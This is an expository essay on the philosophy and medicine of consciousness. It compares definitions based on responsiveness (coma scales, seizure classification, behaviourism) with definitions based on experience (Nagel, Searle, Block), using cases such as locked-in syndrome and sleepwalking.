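# Defining consciousness by responsiveness or by experience, and what a theory must add

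## What a definition, a test and a theory of consciousness each do

Consciousness is the part of mental life that includes seeing, feeling pain, dreaming and thinking to oneself. Doctors, psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers all study it, but they do not all mean the same thing by the word. In a hospital, a conscious patient is usually one who is awake and reacts sensibly to a question or a touch. Philosophers more often mean *experience*, which many of them call "phenomenal consciousness". In this sense, a being is conscious if it has sensations, feelings or other states that are like something for the one who has them. A healthy adult in the middle of the day is normally conscious in both senses, so nobody has to choose between them. The choice matters in practice when a patient does not answer, or when a creature has never been able to answer.

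### Five cases, sorted twice

The cases to consider are a person in conversation, a dreaming sleeper, a patient who is wide awake but can move only her eyes, a sleepwalker, and an octopus reaching for a crab.

One way to sort them is by responsiveness, meaning appropriate, non-reflex behaviour in reaction to a stimulus or speech. The person in conversation has it and the dreamer does not. The octopus has it too, if hunting a crab counts as more than a reflex. The other two need more explanation.

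The patient who can move only her eyes has locked-in syndrome. The usual cause is damage to the front of the pons, a part of the brainstem, most often from a stroke. The damage cuts the motor pathways to the body but leaves thinking intact. *Locked-in syndrome in Sweden, an explorative study of persons who underwent rehabilitation* lists five signs that doctors look for: eyes that stay open, basic cognitive abilities, little or no voice, paralysis or severe weakness of all four limbs, and communication mainly by blinking or eye movement. Whether such a patient counts as responsive depends on the test, because she can look up when asked but can't squeeze a hand. Physicians sometimes take these patients to be in a coma. According to the *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, the right diagnosis usually takes between two and a half months and four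 to six years, and a relative makes it in 55% of cases and the treating physicians in 23%.

Some patients also lose their eye movements. Adama and Bogdan (2025) point out in *Assessing consciousness in patients with locked-in syndrome using their EEG* that there is then no ground truth about whether the patient is conscious at a given moment. They also mention one man in this state who spelled out words by changing the firing rates of neurons near an electrode array in his brain. He presumably had experiences before the electrodes gave him a way to respond.

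A sleepwalker has only partly woken from non-REM sleep (the stages without rapid eye movements). Sleepwalkers can leave the bed, handle objects and even hold a conversation, so they are somewhat responsive, and an observer might well think they are awake.

Sorting the same five by experience puts the person in conversation, the dreamer and the locked-in patient in the same group, although the dreamer shows no response and the locked-in patient responds only to an examiner who watches her eyes. The sleepwalker could belong in either group. Cataldi, Stephan and colleagues (2024), in *Shared EEG correlates between non-REM parasomnia experiences and dreams*, recorded 22 patients during a normal night and again after 25 hours without sleep, when they also played sounds to trigger episodes. After 57 episodes, the examiner called the patient by name and asked about the most recent experience. Patients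 described an experience after 56% of these episodes, said after another 25% that they had experienced something but could not say what, and reported no experience after 19%. One man who had sat up in bed looking frightened said afterwards that he had simply turned over.

These were small episodes, mostly a confused half-waking of around half a minute, and nobody left the bed, so the percentages are not a safe guide to episodes in which someone gets up and walks. Valomon, De Cuntis and colleagues (2026), in *High-density EEG signature of NREM sleep parasomnia episodes*, found a similar mixture in other patients. These patients reported an experience after 33% of simple confused awakenings, in which they did little more than look around, and after 61% of complex ones, which involved purposeful action. More than a third of the complex episodes therefore came without any report of experience.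 Both teams asked straight away to limit forgetting, but neither could rule out that patients who reported nothing had forgotten an experience.

Under the philosopher's definition, an octopus is conscious if there is something it is like to be that octopus. The definition provides no way to find out whether there is, and the octopus cannot report what it experiences, if anything.

### Arousal, awareness and connectedness

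Clinicians sort patients by arousal and awareness. *Arousal* is wakefulness, which they judge at the bedside mainly by whether the eyes are open. *Awareness* is evidence that a person registers himself or his surroundings. *Quantifying arousal and awareness in altered states of consciousness* explains awareness as subjective experience, such as seeing a blue triangle instead of a red circle, and notes that doctors infer it from a patient's ability to follow commands. Doctors therefore use the word for both the experience that interests them and the response they treat as a sign of it.

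Arousal is a poor guide to experience. Patients in a vegetative state open their eyes and cycle between sleep and waking, but show no behavioural sign of awareness. Dreamers have experiences with low arousal, sometimes in deep non-REM sleep. Luppi, Cain and colleagues (2021), in *Mechanisms Underlying Disorders of Consciousness*, therefore conclude that arousal is probably neither sufficient nor necessary for consciousness, though it may well be a precondition for responding.

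They rely on a framework from anaesthesia. Sanders, Tononi and colleagues (2012), in *Unresponsiveness ≠ Unconsciousness*, distinguish consciousness, connectedness and responsiveness. Consciousness here means subjective experience of any kind. Connectedness is experience of one's actual surroundings, so that what happens in the room affects what one experiences. Responsiveness is behaviour. Connectedness is a useful concept for anaesthetists because their job is to prevent the experience of surgery, and a patient who dreams of a beach throughout the operation has not experienced surgery. Boly, Sanders and colleagues (2013), in *Consciousness and responsiveness*, report that some specialists find such dreams acceptable for this reason.

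Dreaming is the everyday example of experience without connection, and the drug ketamine can also produce this state. In sleep paralysis, a person is connected but unresponsive. The paralysis of REM sleep continues briefly after waking, so the person perceives the bedroom but cannot move. The five cases are classified as follows.

| Case | Arousal | Responsive | Connected | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
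| Person in conversation | High | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dreaming sleeper | Low | No | Mostly not | Yes |
| Locked-in patient | High | With the eyes, if at all | Yes | Yes |
| Sleepwalker | Partial | To a degree | Sometimes | After some episodes, going by reports |
| Octopus | High | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |

The octopus has an "unknown" under connectedness because connectedness in this framework is a kind of experience, which requires information from the outside to enter into what the animal experiences. An octopus plainly picks up a great deal about its tank, but nobody has established whether it experiences anything.

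*Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* lists what a person needs to respond to a command: she must perceive it, be sufficiently aroused, select an action and have a working motor pathway. To tell somebody about it later, she also needs memory. A lack of response does not show which of these failed. In a locked-in patient, the motor pathway has failed, but the other requirements for responding are met.

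### Conscious creatures and conscious states

Part of the confusion is grammatical. People apply "conscious" to whole creatures and also to particular states of mind, and Rosenthal and Weisberg (2025), in *Concepts and definitions of consciousness*, argue that the two uses need separate treatment. A creature is conscious, in their terms, when it is awake and responsive to what reaches its senses. A mental state, such as a perception or a thought, is conscious when it is not one of those that go on outside the stream of consciousness. Subliminal perception is their example of the other kind: a person sees a word that flashes by too fast to notice, and it affects what she does next, but the seeing is not conscious. (They add a third use, being conscious *of* something, as when one sees a cup.)

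On this scheme the dreamer is an unconscious creature with conscious states, which is consistent because "conscious" means something different for creatures than for states. A conscious creature can also have mental states that are not conscious. A wide-awake person has plenty of them, and Rosenthal and Weisberg are willing to consider that lizards and frogs never have conscious states. The same might be true of an octopus. It is a conscious creature because it is awake and active, but that leaves open whether any of its states is conscious. Sorting by responsiveness therefore follows the creature sense fairly closely, while sorting by experience depends, more or less, on whether the creature has any conscious states.

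### What fever can teach

The distinction between a definition, a test and a theory also applies to fever. "Fever" means, roughly, that a body is abnormally hot because of illness. Someone who knows this definition can understand the sentence "she has a fever" without knowing whether it is true. To test whether it is, a hospital takes her temperature and counts her as feverish if it is above a chosen threshold, commonly 38 °C. Neither the definition nor the test explains what fever depends on. That requires a theory of infection and of the body's reaction to it. When microbes invade, immune cells release substances that act on the brain and raise the set point at which the body holds its temperature.

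Once doctors have the theory, they can use it to recognize when a high thermometer reading is not a fever. A runner with heatstroke may have a temperature of 40 °C because she has produced more heat than she could shed, but her set point has not moved. By the theory she has no fever, and the usual fever drugs will not bring her temperature down.

The *extension* of a term is the set of things it is true of. "Feverish" means the same in a healthy town as in one with an epidemic, but its extension is larger in the second town, and knowing what the word means doesn't tell you who has a fever. Two terms can also differ in meaning and have the same extension. The hospital's sense of "conscious" and the philosopher's differ in extension as well as meaning, because a dreamer has experience but doesn't respond. If everything that responds had experience, and everything with experience responded,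 the two senses would have the same extension and doctors could safely ignore the difference in meaning.

### Four tools

A **dictionary definition** records how people use a word. People use "conscious" to mean awake and responsive, and also to mean having sensations or thoughts, so a dictionary lists both senses. This helps someone learning English, but it cannot show which sense a neurologist should adopt or whether octopuses are conscious.

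An **operational definition** fixes a term by naming a test. In *Foundations of Human Consciousness*, Scheinin, Kantonen and colleagues (2021) gave healthy volunteers an anaesthetic and played them ten recorded sentences, half of which ended in a word that made no sense. The volunteers were asked to press a handle with one hand if the sentence made sense and with the other if it didn't. "Unresponsive" meant no presses out of ten. Any laboratory can repeat this test, and two observers will hardly ever disagree about the score. Scheinin and colleagues also woke the volunteers and asked what they had experienced while unresponsive, and most reported having experienced something. Problems arise when someone takes "pressed the handle zero times" to mean "was unconscious". As Alkire, Hudetz and Tononi (2008) point out in *Consciousness and Anesthesia*, anaesthesia certainly takes away responses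 and memories, but how far it takes away consciousness is harder to establish.

The inference in the other direction, from a response to experience of the surroundings, looks safer. Scheinin and colleagues count anyone who still responds as connected. That seems fair for people who are sorting sensible sentences from senseless ones, but sleepwalkers are a reason not to make it a general rule. Cataldi and colleagues collected 18 experiences after episodes set off by a sound, and only two contained anything that might have been the sound.

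A **definition by example** points to clear cases and to whatever separates them. Boly and colleagues quote a well-known one that describes consciousness as "what abandons us every night when we fall into dreamless sleep". Waking life and dreams are the positive cases, dreamless sleep is the negative one, and everyone is supposed to know the difference from their own experience. This definition picks out experience without referring to behaviour, which the handle test cannot do.

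The definition's negative example, dreamless sleep, is less clear than it looks, though. In *Assessing sleep consciousness within subjects using a serial awakening paradigm*, Siclari, LaRocque and colleagues (2013) woke seven people repeatedly over 44 nights and needed a separate category for the answer "I was experiencing something but do not remember what". Nilsen, Juel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Are we really unconscious in "unconscious" states?* that a person's own report of having been unconscious can be as unreliable as the behavioural signs. The definition probably still works, since it requires only that *some* sleep is dreamless, not that anyone can tell which. The harder problem is that all the examples are human. To apply the word to an octopus, we need to know which of the many differences between waking and dreamless sleep matters.

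A **theory** of consciousness is a general claim about which physical or functional properties a system must have in order to have experience. According to global workspace theory, which Rosenthal and Weisberg describe, a mental state is conscious when it is widely available to other processes in the mind. According to recurrent processing theory, a perception is conscious when signals in the relevant sensory part of the brain run backwards as well as forwards. If such a theory were true and precise enough, it would apply even to creatures that nobody has asked about their experience.

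A theory of consciousness depends on the definition it starts from. Rosenthal and Weisberg show that a thinker who defines consciousness as something that no other terms can explain has ruled out an explanatory theory before looking at any evidence. Theories can also influence definitions. Victor Lamme, the neuroscientist behind recurrent processing theory, would let findings about the brain override what people report about their own experience. A doctor may likewise overrule the thermometer in a case of heatstroke, but the doctor has other evidence, such as blood tests and the course of the illness. The main independent check on a theory of experience is what people say about their own, which Lamme proposes to overrule. An octopus can't give such reports at all. Which of the four tools, then, alone or in combination, can we use to determine whether a given system has experience?

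## Consciousness defined by responsiveness

Hospitals mostly use an operational definition of consciousness, which does not require a view about the nature of experience. When an ambulance brings in someone with a head injury, a doctor speaks to the patient, presses on a fingertip and scores the responses.

### Two patients on the Glasgow Coma Scale

The best-known procedure of this kind is the Glasgow Coma Scale, which the neurosurgeons Graham Teasdale and Bryan Jennett published in 1974. The University of Glasgow, in *The Glasgow Coma Scale at 50* (2024), calls it the world's most-used clinical tool for assessing and treating brain injuries. The examiner scores the patient's best response for eyes, speech and movement, then adds up the results, so totals run from 3 to 15. (The original had only five steps for movement. The present version separates a normal bending of the arm from an abnormal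 one.)

| Score | Eyes | Speech | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | – | – | Obeys commands |
| 5 | – | Knows who and where she is, and the date | Reaches for the spot that hurts |
| 4 | Open by themselves | Confused | Pulls away normally |
| 3 | Open to sound | Single words | Bends the arm abnormally |
| 2 | Open to pressure | Sounds only | Stiffens and straightens the arm |
| 1 | Stay closed | None | None |

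Suppose a man opens his eyes only when a doctor presses on his fingertip, which scores 2 on the Glasgow Coma Scale. He groans (2) and pulls his hand away (4), so his total is 8. A woman with locked-in syndrome has her eyes open (4) but makes no sound (1) and moves no limb (1), so her total is 6. By convention, a total of 8 or less is classed as severe, which includes both patients. The woman scores lower, although she is fully aware and can understand everything the doctor says.

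Part of the problem is that the three scores are added together. Ten different combinations of eye, speech and movement scores add up to 6, so examiners have good reason to report all three. A colleague who hears "four, one, one" may at least wonder about a patient who is wide awake but completely still. Current guidance also tells examiners to write "not testable" instead of 1 when paralysis or a breathing tube prevents a response. The woman would avoid a total of 6 this way only if the examiner already knew that she was paralysed and not unconscious, which doctors often take months to find out.

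The Glasgow Coma Scale website describes the scale as a way to communicate about a patient's level of consciousness, and in the next sentence describes the findings as a way to follow trends in responsiveness. The two descriptions may well be equivalent for the man, but not for the woman.

### Which responses count

The Glasgow scale suits the first hours and days after an injury. Weeks later, when a patient may have opened her eyes but still says nothing, specialists need finer distinctions. Many use the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised, which Joseph Giacino, Kathleen Kalmar and John Whyte published in 2004. Its six parts cover hearing, vision, movement, mouth and voice, communication, and arousal, and the maximum score is 23. The diagnosis depends less on the total than on which items the patient passes.

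| Category | What the examiner finds |
|---|---|
| Coma | The eyes stay closed even under pressure, and any movement is a reflex |
| Vegetative state | The eyes open, but the patient only startles, groans, pulls away from pressure or makes other reflex movements |
| Minimally conscious state, minus | The eyes fix on something or follow a moving mirror, the patient reaches for an object, or one hand goes to the sore spot on the other |
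| Minimally conscious state, plus | The patient obeys a command repeatedly, picks out a named object, says an intelligible word or tries to answer yes-or-no questions |
| Emerged from the minimally conscious state | The patient answers simple questions correctly or uses everyday objects properly |

Some years after the scale appeared, researchers added "plus" for patients who show some sign of understanding or producing language and "minus" for those who don't. Patients are classed as minimally conscious rather than vegetative if they show any behaviour that isn't a reflex. Kanai, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Information generation as a functional basis of consciousness*, describe non-reflex behaviour as the clinical sign of consciousness, but add that it is hard to identify from behaviour alone. Hawkins (2026), a specialist in palliative care for patients with brain injuries, mentions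 grimacing and crying in *Can she hear me?* Vegetative patients sometimes do both, and many doctors regard these as reflexes that do not involve the cortex, the brain's outer layer.

The two patients from the Glasgow scale rank in the opposite order on this scale. The man's groan and his withdrawn hand both count as reflexes, so if he can do nothing else, his examination shows no sign of awareness. The woman can look up or down when asked, and the scale includes commands that require only eye movements. Once she and the examiner have agreed on a code, she can also answer questions, which puts her in the highest category. Both scales measure responsiveness, but they rank the patients differently because they count different responses.

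If consciousness is defined by responsiveness, someone has to decide which responses count. On the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised, a patient who moves one hand to a painful spot on the other is minimally conscious, but turning her head towards a sound does not by itself qualify her. Carrière and colleagues argued in 2020 that turning towards a sound should also count, partly because the patients who did it had brain activity more like that of minimally conscious patients. In *Research considerations for prospective studies of patients with coma*, Tinti, Lawson and colleagues (2024) recommend that studies diagnose everyone with a single scale such as this one, but report that specialists still disagree about which items are essential. That disagreement would be odd if "conscious" simply meant "passes the items on the scale". The specialists seem to be asking which items are good signs of something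 beyond the responses themselves.

### Recall and response during a seizure

The International League Against Epilepsy, the professional body for epilepsy specialists, publishes a classification of seizures that doctors use in diagnosis, treatment and research. In the 2017 version, the League sorted focal seizures, which start in one hemisphere of the brain, by whether the patient's "awareness" was impaired. It defined awareness as recall, the patient's ability to say afterwards what had happened during the seizure.

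*Updated classification of epileptic seizures* (Beniczky, Trinka and colleagues, 2025) replaced the League's term "awareness" with "consciousness", defined operationally by recall and responsiveness together. A patient is responsive if she answers and carries out movements normally during the seizure, and a reply that takes much longer than usual counts as impaired. The League changed the term because "awareness" translates badly into Spanish, French, Portuguese and German, and because doctors had begun to write "impaired awareness" for patients who merely failed to respond, which the term did not mean. Also, a child under four or five often cannot say what she remembers, but a doctor can still see whether she reacts. Of the working group's 37 members, 35 voted in anonymous rounds and the two moderators abstained. A proposal needed more than two thirds of the votes to pass.

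Doctors often have information about only one of the two components, responsiveness and recall. A husband may have seen that his wife did not answer him, for instance, but nobody asked her later what she remembered. *A practical guide to the updated seizure classification 2025* (Beniczky, Trinka and colleagues, 2025) classifies a seizure as one with impaired consciousness if the doctor could test only one component and it was impaired. The guide calls this rule pragmatic and mentions driving safety. If both results are available and they conflict, it advises doctors to consider carefully whether consciousness was preserved after all. The position paper, published a few months earlier, simply classified consciousness as impaired if either component was. When the doctor has no information about either component, the seizure is called "focal", without a classification of consciousness.

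Both documents warn that some effects of a seizure can mimic impaired consciousness, so doctors should rule them out where they can. A patient may fail to respond because the seizure has paralysed her or disrupted her understanding of speech (receptive aphasia). She may fail to remember because the seizure has affected only her memory (isolated amnesia).

The practical guide describes problems such as paralysis as local deficits that can affect responsiveness or recall "independently of consciousness itself". But if consciousness during a seizure were just recall and responsiveness, a patient who could neither answer nor remember would have impaired consciousness whatever the cause, even if it were paralysis. So the term seems to mean something beyond the two tests that officially define it.

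The League does not settle what that something is. It might be experience, or it might be a broader set of abilities. The position paper quotes a list of such abilities by the neurologist Pierre Gloor, which includes attending, perceiving, relating what one perceives to one's own memories, and reacting voluntarily. On this second view, a patient whose right arm is paralysed remains conscious because she can still respond with her left, and the explanation does not need to mention experience. The view handles the loss of a single ability quite well. It works less well when a seizure takes away speech, movement and memory at once, because the patient then shows none of her abilities. A doctor who still wants to say that she might have been conscious needs to explain what would make that true.

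In a similar example from the League, a 25-year-old woman has seizures that begin with about 30 seconds of an intense feeling that familiar music is playing. She hears people talking but realizes afterwards that she could not make out what they were saying. Witnesses say that she reacts to neither speech nor touch. The position paper lists receptive aphasia among her symptoms and classifies the seizure as one with impaired consciousness. In the philosopher's sense she was conscious for at least part of it, since she describes what she heard. The classification is still defensible, because trouble understanding speech would not explain why she did not react to touch, but the example shows how much the two senses can differ within one short seizure. Typical absence seizures, the brief blank spells that mostly affect children, can raise the same problem. The patient usually does not respond,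 yet occasionally repeats afterwards the test words spoken by the examiner during the seizure.

### What these definitions do well

Doctors have good reasons for defining consciousness by responsiveness. They need to agree with one another. An examiner can see whether a patient obeys a command and can tell the next shift in words that everyone understands the same way, whereas "she seemed to be having experiences" would mean something different to every listener. The assessment also has to be quick. A Glasgow score takes a few minutes at most, and a doctor can repeat it every hour. If the score falls from 14 to 11, the patient may be bleeding inside the skull, and the surgeon should find out at once.

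After a head injury, patients with lower scores are also more likely, on average, to die or remain severely disabled. This makes the scale useful even to someone who thinks it has nothing to do with experience. A low score usually goes with widespread brain damage. Locked-in patients are a rare exception, but the scale is still worth having because it works for most patients with head injuries.

Tinti and colleagues point out that nobody has established a biological definition of consciousness, and they regard the reliance on behaviour as a pragmatic consequence. Surgeons cannot wait for an agreed theory before they operate. Leaving out the word "consciousness" is unlikely to avoid the problem, because doctors would still have to decide what to record, whom to scan and what to tell the family.

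Some decisions depend on responsiveness itself, rather than on something it indicates. An epilepsy patient who hears beautiful music during her seizures but cannot brake should not drive, whatever the quality of her experience. But when a family asks whether a patient is in pain, they want to know what he feels, not whether he will react when someone presses on his finger, which they can see for themselves. The case for defining consciousness by responsiveness is therefore strongest when a decision depends on what a patient can do or how badly the brain is injured, and weakest when it depends on what the patient feels.

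### A measure or a meaning

A doctor who says "she is unconscious, she scored 5" may be treating responsiveness as a *measure* of consciousness, as a thermometer reading is a measure of fever. In that case the measure can be wrong, and he should change his mind if better evidence turns up. Or he may be treating responsiveness as what the word "conscious" *means*. Then he can still make a mistake in carrying out the test, but a patient who really doesn't respond can't turn out to have been conscious.

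Most specialists treat responsiveness as a measure of consciousness. Tinti and colleagues report that guidelines suggest examining patients at the bedside, by EEG and by brain imaging, and classifying them by the highest level that any of these reveals. This makes sense only if the bedside examination can miss something, as it does with patients whose brain activity is the only sign that they are following commands. Still, the view that a term's meaning is set by the tests for it has a serious history, and some of the phrases that doctors use come from it.

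In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), the physicist Percy Bridgman argued that a concept should contain nothing beyond the procedure for applying it, or, in his words, "the concept is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". Einstein had impressed him by showing that physicists had talked for centuries about distant events happening "at the same time" without saying how anyone would check. Bridgman's view became known as *operationalism*, and its main attraction was that it makes idle talk difficult. Bridgman also accepted its strange consequence that a different procedure gives a different concept. A length measured with a rod and a length measured with light signals are strictly two kinds of length, even when the numbers agree.

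In the hospital, this would mean one concept of consciousness for the Glasgow scale, another for the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised and a third for seizures. The scales could not give contradictory results for the locked-in woman, because they would measure different things. The League also could not have improved its definition in 2025, only replaced one concept with another. Yet Beniczky and colleagues criticize the 2017 version for leaving out responsiveness, which they call an essential aspect of consciousness, so they must have had some idea of what consciousness was before they chose the tests. Their definition is operational in the weaker sense that it tells doctors what to do, which does not commit anyone to Bridgman's theory of meaning.

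A group of philosophers made a similar proposal about all our words for the mind. Carl Hempel argued in 1935 that the meaning of a statement lies in the conditions that would verify it. He thought "Paul has a toothache" means that Paul weeps and makes certain gestures, that he answers "I have a toothache" when someone asks what is the matter, that a dentist would find a decayed tooth, and so on. On this view, called *logical behaviourism*, the statement about Paul's mind is only shorthand for these conditions. Hempel also included changes in Paul's blood pressure and nervous system, so his list was not limited to responses.

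Gilbert Ryle's version, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), relied on dispositions. A glass is fragile even if nobody drops it, because it would break if somebody did. Ryle thought many words for the mind work the same way. To call a man vain is to say how he tends to behave, for instance that he would talk about himself a good deal and resent a joke at his expense, rather than to report a hidden event inside him. Dispositions make a better definition than actual responses because people can have them without exercising them. A sleeping Frenchman still knows French, and a paralysed woman may still have the disposition to answer even though she is not answering now. Ryle was less sure about sensations, and he opened his chapter on them by warning that something was seriously wrong with it. Norman Malcolm later defended a related view of dreams, which he tied to what people say on waking.

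### People who never show their pain

Hilary Putnam attacked the behavioural account of sensations in "Brains and Behavior" (1963). He imagined a community of "super-spartans", whose adults have trained themselves, for strong ideological reasons, never to wince, scream or groan, however much something hurts. When asked, they will say in a pleasant, even voice that the pain is terrible, but they show none of the behaviour that supposedly defines "pain". It seems obvious that they still feel it.

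A behaviourist can point out that the community still talks about pain, and talking is behaviour. Putnam therefore wrote a second version, in which the community has gone on like this for so long that its members no longer admit to having pains. They pretend not to know the word, and even their children are born with the adults' attitude. They all still feel pain and dislike it. If this is possible, being in pain cannot be the same as showing it or being disposed to show it. Putnam compared pain to a disease such as polio. Doctors first identified polio by its symptoms, but the word refers to whatever causes the symptoms, so a person can have the disease and show none of them.

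A behaviourist can reply that the super-spartans do have the right disposition, but that another one masks it. They *would* scream if they stopped wanting to hide their pain. But this reply mentions wanting, which is another state of mind, and pain, which is what needed defining. Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach had both raised this sort of difficulty in 1957. What a person does depends on what she wants and believes as well as on what she feels, so a definition in terms of behaviour keeps having to mention other mental states.

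Another reply is that the second story makes no sense. We learn the word "pain" from people who cry out, and people can hide pain only because others show it. If a whole species has never shown anything, it is unclear what would make its inner state pain rather than an itch, or nothing. Putnam answered that there could be another kind of evidence. He imagined scientists who pick up waves from these people's brains and decode their unspoken thoughts. The behaviourist may accept that, since Hempel's list included the nervous system. But then brain activity is part of the definition, so the view no longer defines consciousness by responsiveness.

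I think Putnam's argument about pain succeeds, but his example weakens the hospital's definition less than people might expect. A super-spartan walks around, holds conversations and would score 15 out of 15 on the Glasgow scale. He is a counterexample to the claim that a particular state, pain, consists in behaviour, but not to the claim that a conscious creature is a responsive one. A counterexample to the second claim would be someone who has experiences and does not respond at all. Candidates include locked-in patients who have lost even their eye movements, and the anaesthetized volunteers who pressed no handle and later described what they had experienced.

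Ryle's account of dispositions lets the behaviourist say that a completely locked-in patient is conscious because she is still disposed to respond, and would do so if her motor pathways worked. An array of electrodes did allow at least one man in this state to respond. But a patient in a deep coma would also respond if surgeons could repair enough of his brain. The behaviourist needs to explain why repairing a pathway reveals consciousness that was already there, while repairing the cortex or the brainstem's arousal system creates it. The League's warning about paralysis and aphasia depends on the same distinction between a local deficit and an impairment of consciousness. Drawing that distinction requires knowing which parts of the brain consciousness depends on and which only carry messages in and out. Observing the two patients' responses can't establish this, because neither patient responds.

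### From "no evidence" to "insensate"

It is easy to mistake a measure of consciousness for its definition. A well-known example is *Medical aspects of the persistent vegetative state*, a consensus statement by the Multi-Society Task Force on PVS (1994). The Task Force, made up of representatives from five American medical societies, set out to summarize what doctors knew about the persistent vegetative state (PVS).

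The Task Force's diagnostic criteria are carefully worded. The first, which Borthwick quotes in *The permanent vegetative state*, requires "no evidence of awareness of self or environment" and an inability to interact with others. The next requires no evidence of purposeful or voluntary responses to sights, sounds, touch or painful stimuli. Except for the inability to interact, which is a claim about the patient, these criteria concern what an examiner has failed to find. But the statement's summary describes the vegetative state itself as a condition of "complete unawareness", and in a passage Hawkins quotes, the Task Force concludes that these patients are "unaware and insensate" and therefore lack the cortical capacity to be conscious of pain.

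"Unaware" here can mean either that the patient does not respond or that the patient has no experience. The examination establishes that the patient does not respond, but "insensate" does not follow from this, because a person can feel something and not react. "Insensate" would follow if the patient had no experience, but the examination could establish that only if any patient who had experiences would have shown them to the examiner, and the case of the locked-in woman is enough to raise doubt about that. The conclusion looks stronger than it is when a reader takes "unaware" in the first sense while looking at the evidence and in the second while thinking about pain.

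The Task Force relied on more than bedside observation. Autopsies had already shown severe damage to the cortex or connected structures in many of these patients, and scans had shown that their brains used far less energy than normal. These findings give a better reason to think that the patients feel nothing than bedside observation does. The word "therefore" would also make more sense if the argument ran the other way, from the damaged cortex to the absence of pain.

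A doctor who believes that a patient cannot feel pain has little reason to prescribe painkillers. Hawkins argues that doctors should strongly consider them for every patient with a disorder of consciousness, while weighing the risk that they make the patient drowsier and slow rehabilitation. She also cites Panksepp and colleagues, who object that the usual view puts too much weight on the cortex, since structures beneath it take part in pain and emotion. The argument from brain damage also needs the premise that a creature cannot feel pain without a functioning cortex. That premise is part of a theory of consciousness, and a doctor cannot infer it from the patient's failure to respond.

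## Consciousness defined by sensation and feeling

People who ask whether a patient can feel pain are using "conscious" in its other main sense, which concerns sensations and feelings. A definition of this kind requires no examiner or list of responses, but it is much harder to put into words, as dictionary writers have found.

### What the dictionaries offer

*Webster's Third New International Dictionary* (1966) gives seven senses of "consciousness". One is concern, as in "class consciousness", and another is a term from psychoanalysis. A third is the waking life to which a person returns after sleep, a trance or a fever, which is close to what doctors mean by the word. The rest describe the mind in general, including awareness of "an inward psychological or spiritual fact" and a state or activity "characterized by sensation, emotion, volition, or thought".

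The current *Cambridge English Dictionary* defines consciousness as "the state of being awake, thinking, and knowing what ...". Taken literally, this excludes people who are dreaming, while the sense in Webster's that mentions sensation and emotion includes them.

The psychologist Stuart Sutherland defined consciousness in his *Macmillan Dictionary of Psychology* (1989) as "The having of perceptions, thoughts, and feelings; awareness". He added that nobody can define the term without using words that make sense only to someone who already understands it. He was also dismissive of the literature, ending the entry with "Nothing worth reading has been written on it." He warned against confusing consciousness with self-consciousness, since being aware of the outside world is enough to be conscious.

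That last remark is unfair, but anyone with a dictionary can check the complaint about circularity. Webster's defines consciousness in terms of awareness and sensation. Merriam-Webster, the same publisher's current dictionary, defines a sensation as awareness of something like heat or pain, or as a state of consciousness with a bodily cause. It defines "experience" as the conscious events that make up a person's life, so looking up either word leads back to consciousness within two or three steps.

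Every dictionary contains some circular definitions, because it defines a limited set of words using one another. This isn't a problem for a reader who already knows one of the words from elsewhere, and most people know "pain" from having been hurt. Defining consciousness as "awareness" is less helpful because the word can mean too many things. If a creature is aware whenever it detects and reacts to something in its surroundings, then a bacterium swimming towards sugar is conscious, but if it must also be aware of being aware, a newborn baby may not be. Most people want "aware" to mean having an experience, which is what they were trying to explain.

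### "Something it is like"

Philosophers most often describe this kind of consciousness in terms taken from Thomas Nagel's article "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" (1974). Nagel proposed that an organism has conscious mental states if and only if there is something it is like to be that organism, for the organism itself. Bats find their way by shrieking and listening for the echo. A zoologist might work out exactly how a bat's brain uses the echo to calculate a moth's distance and still not know what this is like for the bat. He can imagine hanging upside down in an attic, but that tells him at most what it would be like for *him* to live as a bat does.

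Nagel assumed that bats have experience and thought that many other animals do too. But he admitted that it is difficult to say in general what counts as evidence of experience.

The philosopher Peter Hacker has called Nagel's phrase "malconstructed". "What is it like?" normally asks for a comparison, as when a child asks what snake tastes like and is told it tastes like chicken. Nagel had foreseen this objection and explained in a footnote that he meant how the experience is for the subject, not what it resembles. This helps, but "for" doesn't always imply experience. A drought is bad for a cactus, and nobody concludes that the cactus feels anything. "For the subject" therefore has to mean something like "in the subject's experience", which makes the definition circular again.

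Other philosophers also explain their terms for consciousness through one another. In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers (2018) uses "experience", "conscious experience" and "subjective experience" more or less interchangeably for phenomenal consciousness, and explains phenomenal states as states that there is something it is like to be in.

John Searle did not think a definition of consciousness had to explain anything yet. He distinguished analytic definitions, which give the underlying nature of a thing, from common-sense definitions, which only identify what people are talking about. "H₂O" is an analytic definition of water, and chemists took centuries to reach it. Before that, they used something like "the clear liquid in rivers". Searle's common-sense definition of consciousness was the states of sentience and awareness that begin when we wake from a dreamless sleep and continue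 until we fall asleep again, enter a coma or die. He also counted dreams as consciousness.

"Sentience" and "awareness" are also part of the circle, but Searle's readers don't need those words to understand his definition because they have all experienced waking up. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he also said that his conscious states stop when he is under a general anaesthetic. This example is riskier because Scheinin and colleagues' volunteers reported having had experiences while under anaesthesia. But one doubtful example doesn't ruin the definition, just as someone can usually convey the idea of a duck by pointing to a row of ducks with one goose in it.

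### Block's two kinds of consciousness

A woman sees a bus pull up at her stop. It looks a certain way to her, and she can also do things with what she sees: conclude that she is late, run, or shout at the driver. Ned Block argued in "On a Confusion about a Function of Consciousness" (1995) that "conscious" covers both of these and that they are different. *Phenomenal consciousness* is the experience itself. Block thought that the best anyone could do was to point to it. *Access consciousness* he could define by its function. A state is access-conscious if its content is available for reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. (He treated speech as the usual sign of access, though not as a requirement, because he wanted chimpanzees to qualify.)

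Block accused other researchers of confusing experience with access to information when they discussed *blindsight*. Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex insist that they see nothing in part of their visual field. When an experimenter presses them to guess whether an X or an O is there, they are right far more often than chance. Yet a thirsty patient will not reach for a glass of water in that area. Because the patient is not conscious of the glass and also fails to use the information about it, some researchers inferred that the function of consciousness is to let information guide action. Block objected that the patient obviously lacks access, and it is trivial that access makes information available. The case leaves open whether the missing experience would also have helped guide action.

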